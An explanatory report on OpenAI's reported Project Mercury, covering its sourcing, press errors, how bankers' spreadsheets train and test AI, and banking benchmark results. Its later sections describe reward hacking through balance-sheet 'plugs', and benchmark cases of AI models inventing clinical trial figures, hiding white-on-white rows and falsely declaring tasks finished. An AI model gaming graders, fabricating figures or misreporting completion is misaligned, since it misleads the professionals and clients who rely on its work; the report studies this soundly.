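# OpenAI's Project Mercury: paying former bankers to build financial models for AI training

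## What Bloomberg reported, and on what evidence

Project Mercury is the reported code name of an OpenAI effort to collect financial models, the spreadsheets investment bankers use to value companies and deals, and to use them in developing AI. The public learned of it from Bloomberg on 21 October 2025. *OpenAI looks to replace the drudgery of junior bankers’ workload* (El Chmouri, 2025) reported that more than 100 former investment bankers were helping OpenAI's AI learn to build these models, for $150 an hour. The article said the aim was to replace the hours of routine work that junior bankers do. OpenAI had just reached a valuation of $500 billion without yet turning a profit, and the article presented the project as part of the company's push to make its technology more useful to businesses.

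Bloomberg published its story at 10:06 UTC, according to the timestamp on Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Looks to Replace the Drudgery of Junior Bankers’ Workload* (2025), and Fortune ran the full text a few hours later. Most of other outlets' coverage of Project Mercury derives from this short article, so it is important to distinguish its claims based on documents from those based on one person's word and those with no stated source.

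### Junior bankers and their spreadsheets

Investment banks advise companies that want to buy a rival, sell themselves, raise money or renegotiate their debts. Junior bankers, called analysts and associates, do the preparatory work. In his Bloomberg column, *Matt Levine's Money Stuff*, Levine (2025) describes the new analyst as a recent college graduate who prepares materials for client meetings and builds financial models in Excel, reusing pages from earlier pitches. New analysts are not expected to have brilliant insights, and the classic term of praise for them is "detail-oriented".

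El Chmouri says junior bankers work more than 80 hours a week during a live deal. Much of that time goes on repeated requests from superiors to adjust slides, the source of Wall Street's "pls fix" meme. In the Quartz article *OpenAI is paying former investment bankers $300,000 a year*, Baab (2025) treats these years as an apprenticeship that people endure before they either move up or leave. Levine, whom Baab cites, gave this as one reason OpenAI could find recruits, because most junior bankers are gone after two years and those who have left may not mind training a machine to do their old job.

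A financial model uses a banker's stated assumptions to calculate a company's future results, its value or the return on a deal. It is usually built around a three-statement model, which links the income statement (what the company earns), the cash flow statement (what money comes in and goes out) and the balance sheet (what the company owns and owes), so that a change in one carries through to the others.

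A leveraged buyout (LBO) model builds on that core to estimate the return on a company bought largely with borrowed money. Suppose a buyer pays $100 million for a company, borrowing $60 million at 8% interest and putting in $40 million of its own. The company makes $10 million a year before interest and tax, pays tax at 25%, and spends just enough on new equipment to replace what wears out, so its profit equals its spare cash. In the first year, the company pays $4.8 million in interest and $1.3 million in tax. The remaining $3.9 million goes to the lenders, reducing the debt on the balance sheet to $56.1 million. The next year's interest therefore falls to about $4.5 million, which leaves more profit to repay debt. After five years, the company owes about $38 million. If the buyer then sells it for $120 million and repays the debt, it keeps about $82 million, roughly double its original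 $40 million and a return of about 15.4% a year.

A buyer who paid the full $100 million in cash and let the profits of $7.5 million a year accumulate would have made about 9.5% a year on the same sale. Borrowing also magnifies losses. At a sale price of $70 million, the buyer who borrowed gets back $32 million, a fifth less than it put in, while the cash buyer still makes a small profit.

A real model is longer and easier to break. There may be several loans, each with its own rate and schedule. If the lender charges interest on the average balance over the year, the spreadsheet becomes circular, because interest depends on how much debt the company repays, and the repayment depends on how much interest it owes. If one cell refers to the wrong row, the model can produce a plausible but incorrect return.

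### From application to delivery

Applying to Project Mercury involves almost no human contact. Applicants first have an interview of roughly 20 minutes with an AI chatbot, with questions based on their résumés. They then take a test on financial statements, followed by a modeling test.

Applicants who are accepted work flexible hours and must submit one financial model a week. They are told to write a prompt in simple terms and then execute the financial model. The prompt is presumably the request a banker would one day type to the AI, which would make each submission a request paired with a finished answer, though El Chmouri does not say so. The contractors work in Excel and follow the industry's formatting norms, including margin sizes and italics on percentages, which are the kind of details that get a banker's work sent back with a "pls fix".

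A reviewer then comments on the submission, the contractor corrects it, and the corrected work goes into OpenAI's "systems". The article does not make clear whether OpenAI intended to use the corrected spreadsheets as examples for an AI model to imitate or as answer keys for tests.

The contractors also had early access to the AI that OpenAI was creating for this purpose. El Chmouri does not say what they did with it.

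### The source of each claim

Besides OpenAI's spokesperson, Bloomberg's sources were a set of documents and a person familiar with the project who asked for anonymity because the information was not public. El Chmouri attributes some sentences to the documents and some to the person, but leaves a fair number unattributed.

| Claim | Source given in the article |
|---|---|
| The code name Mercury | Documents |
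| Former employees of JPMorgan Chase, Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs | Documents |
| Others from Brookfield, Mubadala, Evercore and KKR | Documents |
| Pay of $150 an hour | The unnamed person |
| Prompts and financial models for restructurings, initial public offerings and other deals | The unnamed person |
| An application with almost no human interaction | The unnamed person |
| The three application stages | None directly, but they follow the person's remark about the application |
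| Flexible work, one financial model a week | The unnamed person |
| Review, correction and delivery to OpenAI | The unnamed person |
| More than 100 participants | None |
| Early access to the AI, and its aim of replacing entry-level tasks | None |
| Current MBA candidates at Harvard and MIT | None |
| Excel and the formatting norms | None |

The headcount has no attribution of its own, but it may well come from the documents, which El Chmouri cites in the next sentence, since reporters rarely repeat "according to" in every line. The documents are hard to evaluate because the article leaves out who wrote them, when, and how many there were.

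The unnamed person's account of recruitment and weekly work deserves more confidence than their account of what happened to the files. Anyone who had applied would know about the chatbot and the modeling test, and anyone on the job would know the hourly rate and the weekly quota. But a contractor who uploads a corrected spreadsheet does not necessarily see where it goes next, and El Chmouri does not say whether this person worked on the project as a contractor, for a data supplier (a company that recruits and pays such experts for AI developers) or inside OpenAI.

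Bloomberg took its headline from the claim that the project aims to replace entry-level tasks, which the article states without attributing it to a source. The claim may paraphrase a document, or it may equally be the reporter's inference about the project's purpose. Either way, the wording refers to replacing tasks and hours of work, which is narrower than replacing the people who do them.

In a short statement to Bloomberg, an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that the company uses experts of various kinds "to improve and evaluate the capability of our models" (meaning AI models) in different fields, and that outside data suppliers recruit, manage and pay them. The phrase "improve and evaluate" suggests that the experts' work is used for both training and testing. OpenAI neither confirmed nor denied any details specific to Mercury, including the code name, the pay, the number of participants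 and the aim of replacing entry-level tasks, and the words that Bloomberg quoted do not mention bankers.

### Errors in the retellings

Other outlets rewrote the story within hours and changed some details. The Quartz headline says OpenAI is paying former bankers $300,000 a year, which assumes $150 an hour for 40 hours a week over 50 weeks. Baab's text includes the condition "if it were full-time", but the headline omits it. El Chmouri gives no hours, only the quota of one financial model a week. A contractor who needed ten hours for each model would make $75,000 over the same 50 weeks.

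*OpenAI's new project could make junior bankers redundant* (CNBCTV18, 2025) credited the story to The Wall Street Journal. It also said that financial institutions were already testing the resulting tools, but it named no source for this, and the claim does not appear in Bloomberg's article. CNBCTV18 then discussed Morgan Stanley's existing use of OpenAI's technology in wealth management, so the writer may have confused the two.

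Four outlets made a more consequential addition, that the contractors assess or refine the AI's output. CNBCTV18 and Storyboard18's *Why OpenAI is hiring 100 ex-bankers* said they gave feedback on it, Datamation's *OpenAI Pays Ex-Bankers to Replace Wall Street With AI* (2025) said they were "grading and tuning" it, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Turns to Wall Street for AI Training Help* said they were refining it. El Chmouri describes only feedback from a reviewer to the contractor. Since the contractors had early access to the AI, it would be unsurprising if someone asked for their opinion of it. But Bloomberg reported only that they built spreadsheets, which are a different kind of training data from scores for an AI's attempts.

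Datamation and PYMNTS also say the contractors build leveraged buyout (LBO) models. El Chmouri mentions leveraged buyouts only when describing what analysts do in general, and gives restructurings and initial public offerings as examples of the contractors' work. LBO models are still a good guess, because the list includes "a range of transaction types" and the participants include former employees of the buyout firm KKR. Both outlets also mention "thousands" of audited financial models, in nearly identical phrases, so the second adds no support to the first. The number is possible, since a hundred people submitting one model a week would produce a thousand in ten weeks. However, Bloomberg gave no total or starting date, and it described a reviewer's check, which is less strict than an audit.

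Other outlets also changed the sourcing. Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Is Paying Ex-Investment Bankers $150 an Hour to Train Its AI* attributed the description of the contractors' tasks to internal documents, whereas El Chmouri had attributed it to the unnamed person. In a follow-up the next day, Fortune (2025) called the documents "leaked", a word Bloomberg had not used. The Decoder's *Bloomberg* article said that the reviewers' comments go straight into OpenAI's training data. In Bloomberg's report, OpenAI receives the corrected work rather than the comments, and the word used is "systems", which The Decoder interpreted as "training data". Several of these outlets wrote that OpenAI had hired the bankers, which is hard to reconcile with the company's statement that suppliers recruit and pay its experts.

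Quartz and The Decoder also altered the wording of OpenAI's statement inside quotation marks. The Decoder's change is harmless. In Quartz, however, Baab extended the sentence to say that the company's goal was "not to replace humans outright". The statement that Bloomberg published contains nothing about replacement, but a reader of Quartz would think that OpenAI had denied that goal.

### Later traces

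No later report appears to have named the supplier, updated the headcount, or established how long the project lasted and whether it has ended.

The name appeared again in late July 2026, when Mercor, a data supplier, advertised a one-week "Finance Sprint within Project Mercury" on behalf of what it called "a leading AI research organization". One *Finance Expert* ad, for people from investment banking, private equity, venture capital and fund formation, offered $151 to $196 an hour. Another, for real assets and project finance, offered $150 to $200. The code name matches the one Bloomberg reported, and the pay is roughly the same.

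The work does not match Bloomberg's account. These recruits were to judge whether finance tasks written for AI systems resembled real professional practice, and to flag missing assumptions or impractical constraints, rather than build a spreadsheet a week. Mercor also asked for at least five years of experience, which would exclude many of the MBA candidates Bloomberg described. However, the project could have changed over nine months, and checking tasks for realism would be a sensible step after collecting them.

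The client could be OpenAI, but Mercor has other customers that fit the same description. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), an article for the Chinese technology site Zhidongxi, names Anthropic and Google DeepMind as customers and puts the share of Mercor's revenue from developers of foundation models at about 91%. "Mercury" is also a fairly common code name, and it is so close to "Mercor" that Mercor might have chosen it.

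Mercor's hiring procedure is a second, weaker hint that it recruited the bankers. Its *General Finance Expert* listing describes a 15-minute interview with an AI followed by a paid three-hour work trial. This resembles the reported chatbot interview and modeling test, but lacks the separate test on financial statements. Scale AI, Surge AI and Handshake AI compete in the same business, and neither Bloomberg nor OpenAI has said which company recruited the bankers.

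OpenAI has since sought banking expertise more openly. In July 2026, *OpenAI is looking to hire a investment banking expert* (Hale, 2026) reported that the company had advertised a job paying about $200,000 for someone to identify uses of AI in finance. Two months later, OpenAI unveiled a version of ChatGPT for financial firms. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told reporters that his team had worked with Morgan Stanley and Evercore to decide on its main features (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI courts Wall Street with ChatGPT for financial services*). Both firms are also on Bloomberg's list of the contractors' former employers, but their advice on the product is separate from the contractors' hourly work building spreadsheets. Turley was explaining how his team chose the features, so his remarks don't establish whether those spreadsheets helped train the underlying model.

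## How bankers' spreadsheets can be used to train and test AI

OpenAI has not said how it used the financial models that Project Mercury's contractors built, and El Chmouri's report leaves the question open. Paul Roetzer, the founder of Marketing AI Institute, describes the project as fine-tuning in the institute's *OpenAI’s New Plan to Automate Wall Street*. That is a reasonable guess, but he cites no source for it. Research on similar material suggests that a request paired with a finished spreadsheet could serve as an example for an AI model to imitate, as the basis for scoring the model's own attempts, or as a test.

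### Why developers pay for spreadsheets

AI developers train their systems on enormous amounts of public text, but little of it shows how a banker builds a financial model. Banks keep the files from real deals confidential. When a listed company sells itself, its shareholders usually receive a summary of the valuation, with the bankers' ranges and main assumptions, but not the spreadsheet. Textbooks and online courses offer templates, but these tend to be simplified exercises.

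Some direct evidence suggests that this missing knowledge holds AI back. *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method) that the data supplier Handshake AI built with investment bankers. In an experiment, the bankers added to their requests the definitions and conventions that a colleague would already know, and then guidance on layout. Both additions raised the AI models' scores significantly. Lau and colleagues conclude that training on banking data could supply the missing knowledge. Handshake AI has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the experiment does support it.

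### Imitation, scoring and testing

In supervised fine-tuning, an AI model learns to imitate example answers. The developer gives it the banker's request and adjusts it to make each successive piece of the banker's answer more probable. If the next cell in the example multiplies the opening debt by the interest rate, training makes the model more likely to write that formula in similar places.

A spreadsheet first has to be converted into something an AI model can write, such as a script that fills in the cells. The finished file also doesn't show the order in which the work was done, the failed attempts or the checks. *Agent-R²* (2026), which trains a small AI model to produce office files, therefore uses 3,000 worked examples that include steps such as inspecting the source files and operating the software. Handshake AI asked its bankers for a step-by-step account of how they did each task.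 Bloomberg mentions no such account for Project Mercury, so OpenAI might have had to reconstruct the steps itself.

Reinforcement learning can train an AI model without giving it an example to copy. The model tries the same task several times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the better attempts more likely. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (Mehta and Chen, 2026) uses a version that compares each attempt's score with the average for its group of attempts. If four attempts score 30, 50, 50 and 70, training makes the last more likely and the first less likely. The two in the middle have no effect, and if all four had scored 50, the model would have learned nothing from the task.

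Spreadsheet scores usually come from a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that each attempt passes or fails. The banker's finished file supplies the expected figures. The grader is normally another AI model, and it needs access to the formulas as well as the numbers. *Agent-R²* gives its grader the values, the formulas and an image of each page. Handshake AI's grader, which opens the workbook and runs code on it, agreed with bankers on 88.2% of criteria, slightly more often than the bankers agreed with one another.

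The same pair works as a test only if the developer keeps it out of training, because an AI model that has seen the answer may simply repeat it. Mehta and Chen removed training tasks that shared a document with their document benchmark, then searched the training text for passages that overlapped with the tests. Handshake AI tells developers not to train on its published tasks. It also keeps another set private, which would expose an AI model that had merely learned the public ones.

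Several details in Bloomberg's report best fit training by imitation. The contractors delivered complete financial models, corrected them after review, and followed formatting conventions as specific as italicizing percentages, all of which matters if an AI model will copy their work. But bankers also put formatting into rubrics, and an answer key needs correcting at least as much as an example does. The contractors' early access to the AI would suit rubric-writing, since Handshake AI's bankers compared their own work with an AI's attempt before writing their criteria. However, El Chmouri doesn't mention rubrics, and OpenAI could have produced them later from the finished files.

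The volume of work also doesn't show whether the spreadsheets are meant for reinforcement learning or as worked examples, because the contractors could feasibly produce enough for either. At the reported pace, they would need ten weeks to match the 1,000 tasks that *Agent-R²* uses for reinforcement learning and 30 weeks to match its 3,000 worked examples.

### Scoring a small buyout

For the leveraged buyout (LBO) in the previous section, the banker's prompt might read: "Build a five-year LBO model in Excel. We pay $100 million and borrow $60 million of it at 8%. The company makes $10 million a year before interest and tax, pays tax at 25%, and uses all spare cash to repay the loan. We sell for $120 million. Show our annual return." The banker's own file gives an annual return of 15.4%.

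The rubric below is invented, but it uses Handshake AI's weights of 10 for a critical criterion, 5 for a major one and 3 for a minor one. The first two lines closely resemble criteria in BankerToolBench.

| Criterion | Weight | Flawed attempt |
|---|---|---|
| The balance sheet balances in every year | 10 | Pass |
| Calculated cells hold linked formulas, not typed-in numbers | 10 | Pass |
| The annual return is 15.4%, within 0.1 percentage points | 10 | Fail: 14.7% |
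| The assumptions are stated in one place | 5 | Pass |
| The formatting follows industry norms | 3 | Pass |

The only mistake in the table's attempt is that it charges interest on the original $60 million every year, although the company is steadily repaying the loan. As a result, the model shows the company paying too much interest and still owing $40.5 million at the sale, instead of about $38 million. The balance sheet still balances because everything else is consistent with the mistake. The attempt earns 28 of 38 points, or 74%, even though it gets the buyer's return wrong.

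The flawed attempt could easily have scored 100%. Rubrics often allow a margin around each figure, because two competent bankers can make slightly different choices. One of BankerToolBench's published criteria accepts a company valuation within 5% of the banker's. A 5% margin around 15.4% runs from about 14.6% to 16.2%, which includes the flawed attempt's figure.

Suppose that in a worse attempt the AI model doesn't reduce the debt on the balance sheet as the company repays it, so the two sides differ by $3.9 million after the first year, and the return comes out at 8.4%. This attempt fails on both the balance sheet and the return, and scores 47%. If another attempt makes the same mistake but adds a line called "other assets", with a formula that sets it equal to the remaining gap, the balance sheet balances and the score rises to 74%. That is the same score as for the attempt whose return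 was off by less than a percentage point.

Bankers call such a line a plug, and a reviewer would object to it at once because it hides the error. In reinforcement learning, however, the plugged attempt scores 26 points higher than the honest one, so training makes plugs more likely. This can happen without the AI model intending to deceive anyone. Researchers call it reward hacking when the score goes up but the work gets no better, or gets worse.

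*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect in medicine and science. In one medical run, AI judges using the rubric preferred the trained AI model's answers on 85.8% of prompts. When the judges compared overall quality without the rubric, they preferred the untrained version's answers on 78.4%. The trained version's answers were more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the weight in these rubrics went to things an answer should contain, and under 9% to errors it should avoid. The rubrics were AI-generated and the AI model was small, so the size of the effect may not carry over to bankers' rubrics. The invented LBO rubric has the same weakness, though, because it doesn't penalise a plug.

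One remedy is to penalise known tricks. In Mehta and Chen's training on office software, changing something that had to stay the same reduced the score to zero or below. A grader can also test a spreadsheet on inputs that the prompt never mentioned, using the banker's file to calculate the right answers. If the grader doubles the company's yearly profit before interest and tax to $20 million, a correct financial model gives 25.4%. The one that charges interest on the original loan gives 23.9%, which is outside the 5% margin. A list of expected figures can't provide answers for new inputs, which is one good reason to pay for a working spreadsheet.

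### What expert-written data adds

The evidence closest to Project Mercury comes from Lau and colleagues, who trained two open AI models on 80 of their banking tasks and tested them on the other 20. The only reward was the rubric score. On a scale from 0 to 1, the smaller model rose from 0.01 to 0.13 and the larger from 0.03 to 0.14, using the better of two training methods for each. The scores rose several-fold but remained low. More than half of the attempts collected for training had scored zero, and the models often failed to produce a usable file, so part of the gain may come from learning to produce one. Lau and colleagues saw no reward hacking, but models with such low scores can still improve in many ways without it.

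Mehta and Chen, who work for the data supplier Surge AI, started from a much stronger model, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super. They trained it separately on five sets of expert-built tasks, using only reinforcement learning, and measured gains of 4.5 to 13.8 percentage points on twelve benchmarks. Two of the results concern the kind of office work bankers do. On questions about 100 professional documents, the share of fully correct answers rose from 10.4% to 24.2%. On 100 finance tasks that involve operating business software, the success rate rose from 17% to 27%, though with so few tasks the true gain could be from 1 to 19 points.

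In one of those finance tasks, the AI model was asked to send statements to clients with outstanding balances, following the company's standard policy. The original model never opened the inbox, where a message set a minimum balance, and it sent one statement too many. After training, it read the message first and sent only the correct statement. But training on one kind of expert task did not improve every behavior. The version trained on documents also completed more of the software tasks than the original, but it broke at least one rule in 40.0% of them, up from 34.7%.

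Neither study shows that the tasks had to come from experts, because each compares an AI model before and after training but doesn't repeat the training with cheaper data. Both studies also come from companies that sell expert work.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) trained AI models on medical questions using AI-generated rubrics. The rubrics worked consistently better when the AI that wrote them was given a reference answer. If the same holds in finance, a banker's finished spreadsheet would improve training even if no banker wrote a rubric. However, the AI models in that study are well over a year old, and newer ones may depend less on the reference answer.

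### Rubrics without a banker for every task

BankerToolBench's rubrics contain 150 criteria on average, and bankers spent hundreds of hours writing and refining them. Several groups are now trying to automate this work, including Handshake AI itself. In *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026), its researchers had an AI model draft several rubrics for each task, keep the one that best separated strong answers from weak ones, add missing criteria and remove misleading ones. They then ranked the same answers by the generated rubric and by an expert's. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.428, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. This was the best result of any method they tried, but it is still far too low for the method to replace the expert.

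Imperfect rubrics can still be useful for training. Tkachenko and colleagues trained a small AI model on 1,204 medical prompts with generated rubrics, and its score on 500 other prompts, graded by physicians' criteria, rose by 20.5%. They did not train a second copy on the physicians' own rubrics, which would have shown how much the experts add. They recommend that experts always review the generated rubrics, which they expect to take far less time than writing them from scratch.

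The most developed attempt in finance is *FinAutoRubric* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, September 2026). Experts write general guidance once, on matters such as acceptable evidence, calculation and point allocation. They also screen a bank of 200 task types, for which AI models draft the criteria. For each new question, one AI agent researches the expected figures and writes the rubric. A second agent, using a different developer's AI model, reopens every source and recalculates every value. Ordinary code enforces the rules, and a rubric that keeps failing goes to a human.

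Lee and colleagues compared their generated rubrics with experts' rubrics from three finance benchmarks. Their system reproduced between 41% and 81% of the experts' criteria, including the correct value, while the best competing method reproduced between 33% and 46%. The value matters because answers of 15.4% and 8.4% would both meet a criterion that required only "calculates the return". In a blind comparison on 45 questions, each of three analysts significantly preferred the generated rubrics to the experts'. The analysts were in-house, which weakens the result a little.

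The rubrics were for research questions rather than spreadsheets, and Lee and colleagues did not use them for training. A rubric that grades well may still become unreliable once an AI model has had thousands of attempts to find its gaps. But much of what an LBO rubric needs looks fairly easy to automate. An AI agent can work out the 15.4% from the prompt, and code can check whether the cells contain formulas, though deciding whether $120 million is a sensible sale price is harder.

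If this approach succeeds, developers will need fewer bankers to write criteria line by line, and those they hire will spend more time setting standards, checking difficult cases and judging whether tasks are realistic. If Mercor's July 2026 advertisements concern the same project, they would fit this pattern.

Demand for finished work could last longer. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) starts with good human writing, automatically searches for criteria that distinguish it from an AI model's output, and trains the model on those criteria until the difference fades. So far this has worked on prose, including academic papers and fiction. If it also works on spreadsheets, OpenAI could keep deriving new rubrics from the bankers' financial models long after the contractors have left.

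### The suppliers and the cost

BankerToolBench describes in unusual detail how a data supplier organises this kind of work. To create the tasks, Handshake AI recruited 172 bankers from its own network, most of them analysts or associates, with at least two years' experience. They had to pass an assessment and complete a day's training in writing rubrics. At least four bankers worked on each task: an author, a reviewer who sent it back until both were satisfied, and two final reviewers who could each reject it. In total, the bankers worked more than 5,700 hours.

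Their pay is not public, but Mercor's advertised rates suggest that $150 an hour is still normal for finance experts.

The work also raises a confidentiality problem, because the experience that makes former bankers valuable comes from their employers' deals. Each BankerToolBench task closely mirrors a job that its writer once did at a bank, but the benchmark excludes confidential deal information and relies mainly on company filings and market data. Bloomberg did not report what rules applied to Project Mercury's contractors. A contractor who reopened an old deal file, rather than just reusing a general method, would put a former employer's private information into OpenAI's systems.

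Project Mercury might cost $150,000 to $300,000 a week, or $1,500 to $3,000 per financial model, before suppliers' fees and reviewers' pay. This rough illustration assumes that 100 people each submit one model a week, and that each model takes 10 to 20 hours at $150 an hour. The hours are a guess. BankerToolBench's tasks took bankers five hours on average and up to 21, not counting the time needed to write the prompt or make corrections.

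Adding a detailed rubric and several reviewers costs considerably more. If all 5,700 hours went into BankerToolBench's 100 published tasks, each took 57 hours, which at $150 an hour would come to $8,550 a task and $855,000 in total. The computing cost much less. Generating the larger AI model's practice attempts took about 177 hours on a machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips, or a little over $4,000 at an assumed $3 per chip-hour. *Autorubric* (2026) puts the cost of the AI grader at about $12 for a training run on 402 short prompts. OpenAI's models are far larger and would cost much more to run, but the gap helps explain why a developer would want to get several uses out of every spreadsheet it buys.

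## How well AI now builds financial models

OpenAI has a private test of much the same work that Project Mercury's contractors did. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) describes it as a set of spreadsheet tasks for a junior investment banking analyst, such as building a three-statement model of a Fortune 500 company, with proper formatting and citations, or a leveraged buyout (LBO) model for taking a listed company private. GPT-5.1 averaged 59.1% on these tasks, and GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, averaged 68.4%. OpenAI reported 87.3% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026 and, in *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), 88.5% for GPT-5.5 in April.

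OpenAI has not published the tasks or the rubric, or explained in its announcements who or what does the grading, so the 11.5% that GPT-5.5 missed could be stray formatting or a wrong return on a buyout. The published scores also end with GPT-5.5. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists many other tests of professional work but not this one. OpenAI may have retired the test because scores had levelled off. GPT-5.5 Pro, the more expensive version, got 88.6%, practically the same as GPT-5.5.

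### Did Project Mercury cause the rise?

The timing and type of work are consistent with Project Mercury having contributed to the gains. Contractors were already submitting spreadsheets when Bloomberg reported on the project in October 2025, and the score rose by 29 points between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI also wrote that it had put "a particular focus" on spreadsheets, presentations and documents in GPT-5.4. However, none of the four announcements mentions Project Mercury, and OpenAI's models were improving at many other things over the same months.

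GDPval, another OpenAI test, gives a rough idea of the general trend. Expert judges compare the AI model's work with a professional's across 44 occupations, and the score is the share of comparisons the AI model wins or ties. The table also includes FinanceAgent, a test of financial research, and Terminal-Bench, a test of work done by typing computer commands. All the figures come from OpenAI.

| AI model | Internal banking test | GDPval | FinanceAgent | Terminal-Bench |
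|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 59.1% | – | – | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 68.4% | 70.9% | 59.5% | 62.2% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 79.3% | 70.9% | 54.0% | 77.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.3% | 83.0% | 56.0% | 75.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 88.5% | 84.9% | 60.0% | 82.7% |

From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, the banking score rose by 18.9 points and the GDPval score by 12.1. Both then nearly stopped rising, which suggests that they share a cause. The extra 6.8 points on the banking score can't be credited to the bankers, because that score is an average mark and the GDPval score is a rate of wins and ties. GDPval also contains little financial modeling. *MBABench* (2026), a benchmark of financial spreadsheet tasks, counts only five GDPval tasks that involve financial spreadsheets.

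GPT-5.3-Codex, an AI model specialized in programming, scored 10.9 points higher than GPT-5.2 on the banking test, which is more than half of GPT-5.4's gain over GPT-5.2. It did no better than GPT-5.2 on GDPval, so a general improvement in office work can't explain that part of the gain. Training on bankers' spreadsheets could explain it, but so could better programming, since an AI model typically builds a spreadsheet by writing a script that fills in the cells. GPT-5.3-Codex also gained 15.1 points on Terminal-Bench. Its FinanceAgent score fell, so it probably improved more at producing spreadsheets than at understanding finance.

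Alternatively, Project Mercury may have supplied material for the test rather than for training, since OpenAI uses experts for both. The test would then resemble the contractors' work even if their spreadsheets had never improved a model's score.

OpenAI could distinguish between these explanations by training two copies of the same AI model, adding the bankers' files to the training data of only one, and scoring both on banking tasks written by people outside the project. A third copy, trained instead on an equal number of spreadsheets made by people who had never worked at a bank, would show whether the bankers' expertise mattered or just the practice with spreadsheets. OpenAI has not published such a comparison.

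The best available substitute is BankerToolBench, a banking benchmark from April 2026 written by Handshake AI rather than OpenAI. GPT-5.2 scored 56.1% on it and GPT-5.4 58.1%. On the 37 tasks that Lau and colleagues class as financial modeling and scenario analysis, the gain was less than a point. If the bankers' files caused the large rise on OpenAI's own test, very little of the benefit carried over to assignments written by other bankers. The comparison is imperfect because Lau and colleagues ran both AI models in third-party software and below their highest reasoning setting. But a 2-point gain is hard to reconcile with a broad improvement in banking skills.

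### Whole assignments, judged by bankers

BankerToolBench contains 100 assignments modeled on requests from senior bankers. The AI model receives a folder of files about the deal, called a data room, and can look up market data and company filings as they stood on a given date, but it cannot access the open internet. Most assignments require more than one file, and the figures have to agree across all of them. Of the 100 assignments, 86 involve an Excel workbook, 57 a PDF and 51 a PowerPoint presentation.

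Lau and colleagues tested nine AI models. GPT-5.4 came first but failed nearly half the criteria. GPT-5.2 came second, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 with 53% to 54%. Gemini 2.5 Pro came last with 29%. The bankers had marked some criteria as critical, meaning that a file that failed even one of them would be unacceptable to share with a client. GPT-5.4 met all the critical criteria on only 2% of the assignments.

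Bankers also rated how ready the work of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 was to send to a vice president or managing director, on a five-point scale from "unusable" to "sendable as-is". They gave none of it the top rating. This result is widely repeated as the finding that 0% was client-ready, but a vice president or managing director would normally check the work before a client saw it, so the bar was if anything lower than that phrase implies.

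Only 21 bankers gave the ratings behind this result, in 172 evaluations. The Decoder's *500 investment bankers review AI outputs and find none ready* credits the verdict to everyone who contributed to the benchmark. That total of 502 evidently consists of 322 bankers who answered surveys, 8 whom the researchers interviewed and 172 who built the tasks. The raters often disagreed about which files were nearly good enough, though none thought any file was ready. They saw only AI-generated work, so there is no human figure to compare with the 0%, and junior bankers' first drafts often come back with corrections too.

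According to The Decoder, more than half of the bankers would have used the AI's output as a starting point. Lau and colleagues also estimated how often the work needed light edits at most. They found that a rubric score above 80% was the best predictor of work rated as needing only light edits or none. GPT-5.4 reached that score on 16% of assignments and did so on all three attempts for 13%, so its successes were mostly on the same assignments each time.

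To see what went wrong, the researchers had an AI model find the first clear mistake in each of GPT-5.4's failed attempts:

- **Code and formulas (41%).** For a financial model of Datadog buying PagerDuty, GPT-5.4 did the calculations in a script and pasted the results into Excel as fixed numbers. A banker who changed the purchase price would have seen nothing else change. The file scored 22 out of 100.
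- **Reasoning (27%).** In another merger model, GPT-5.4 added $75 million of expected cost savings to revenue instead of subtracting it from expenses.
- **Finding data (18%).** GPT-5.4 requested the same unavailable filings repeatedly, ignored an error message that explained what to do, and declared the job finished with one document out of five.
- **Invented figures (13%).** Having found no source for a drug made by ASLAN Pharmaceuticals, GPT-5.4 put made-up clinical trial results into a client presentation.

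Invented figures are the most dangerous of these errors for a bank, because they look just like real ones. Pasted numbers are easier to catch, since a reviewer only has to click on a cell to see that it has no formula. Pasted numbers were also the main weakness of Claude Opus 4.6, whose files looked polished but rarely contained working formulas.

### The same work by people

*FrontierFinance* (Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compares AI with human professionals, which BankerToolBench does not. The benchmark, also from April 2026, has 25 tasks, five each for three-statement models, LBO models, mergers, loans and discounted cash flow models, which value a company by its expected future cash. The AI model has to find the company filings on the internet and build the whole spreadsheet. Finance professionals also did 10 of the tasks, taking 18.3 hours on average, and experts graded all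 the results.

The professionals averaged 77.2%, GPT-5.4 70.9% and Claude Opus 4.6 61.8%. GPT-5.4 needed about an hour per task and beat the human professional on three of the ten tasks, including an LBO of the games company Electronic Arts, where it scored 77.1% against 72.2%. The graders judged that one of the humans' ten financial models would take longer to fix than to rebuild from scratch, compared with two of GPT-5.4's and six of Claude Opus 4.6's.

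GPT-5.4 looks much closer to a professional in these results than in BankerToolBench. Even experienced people with plenty of time missed almost a quarter of the marks. The humans' mistakes were different, though. Their spreadsheets worked, but some forecasts were simplistic. Some applied the same growth rate every year without justification, which a senior banker can correct in seconds if the formulas are sound.

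The AI models' mistakes were harder to find. One AI model avoided a standard Excel feature by building about 88 hidden rows, unlabeled and in white text on a white background. Others inserted implausible values to make balance sheets balance, which is the "plug" from the previous section's invented rubric. Reinforcement learning can reward plugs, but the AI models could also have learned to use them elsewhere, so these examples don't prove that reinforcement learning was the cause.

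FrontierFinance also shows that scores depend on the grader. An AI grader gave GPT-5.4's work an average of 87.5% across all 25 tasks, while the experts gave it 70.9% on the ten they graded. The two averages cover different sets of tasks, but Krumdick and colleagues found that the AI grader consistently gave higher marks than people did, even with a detailed rubric. If OpenAI uses an AI grader for its internal test, its 87.3% for GPT-5.4 could be too high for the same reason.

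### Results since the spring

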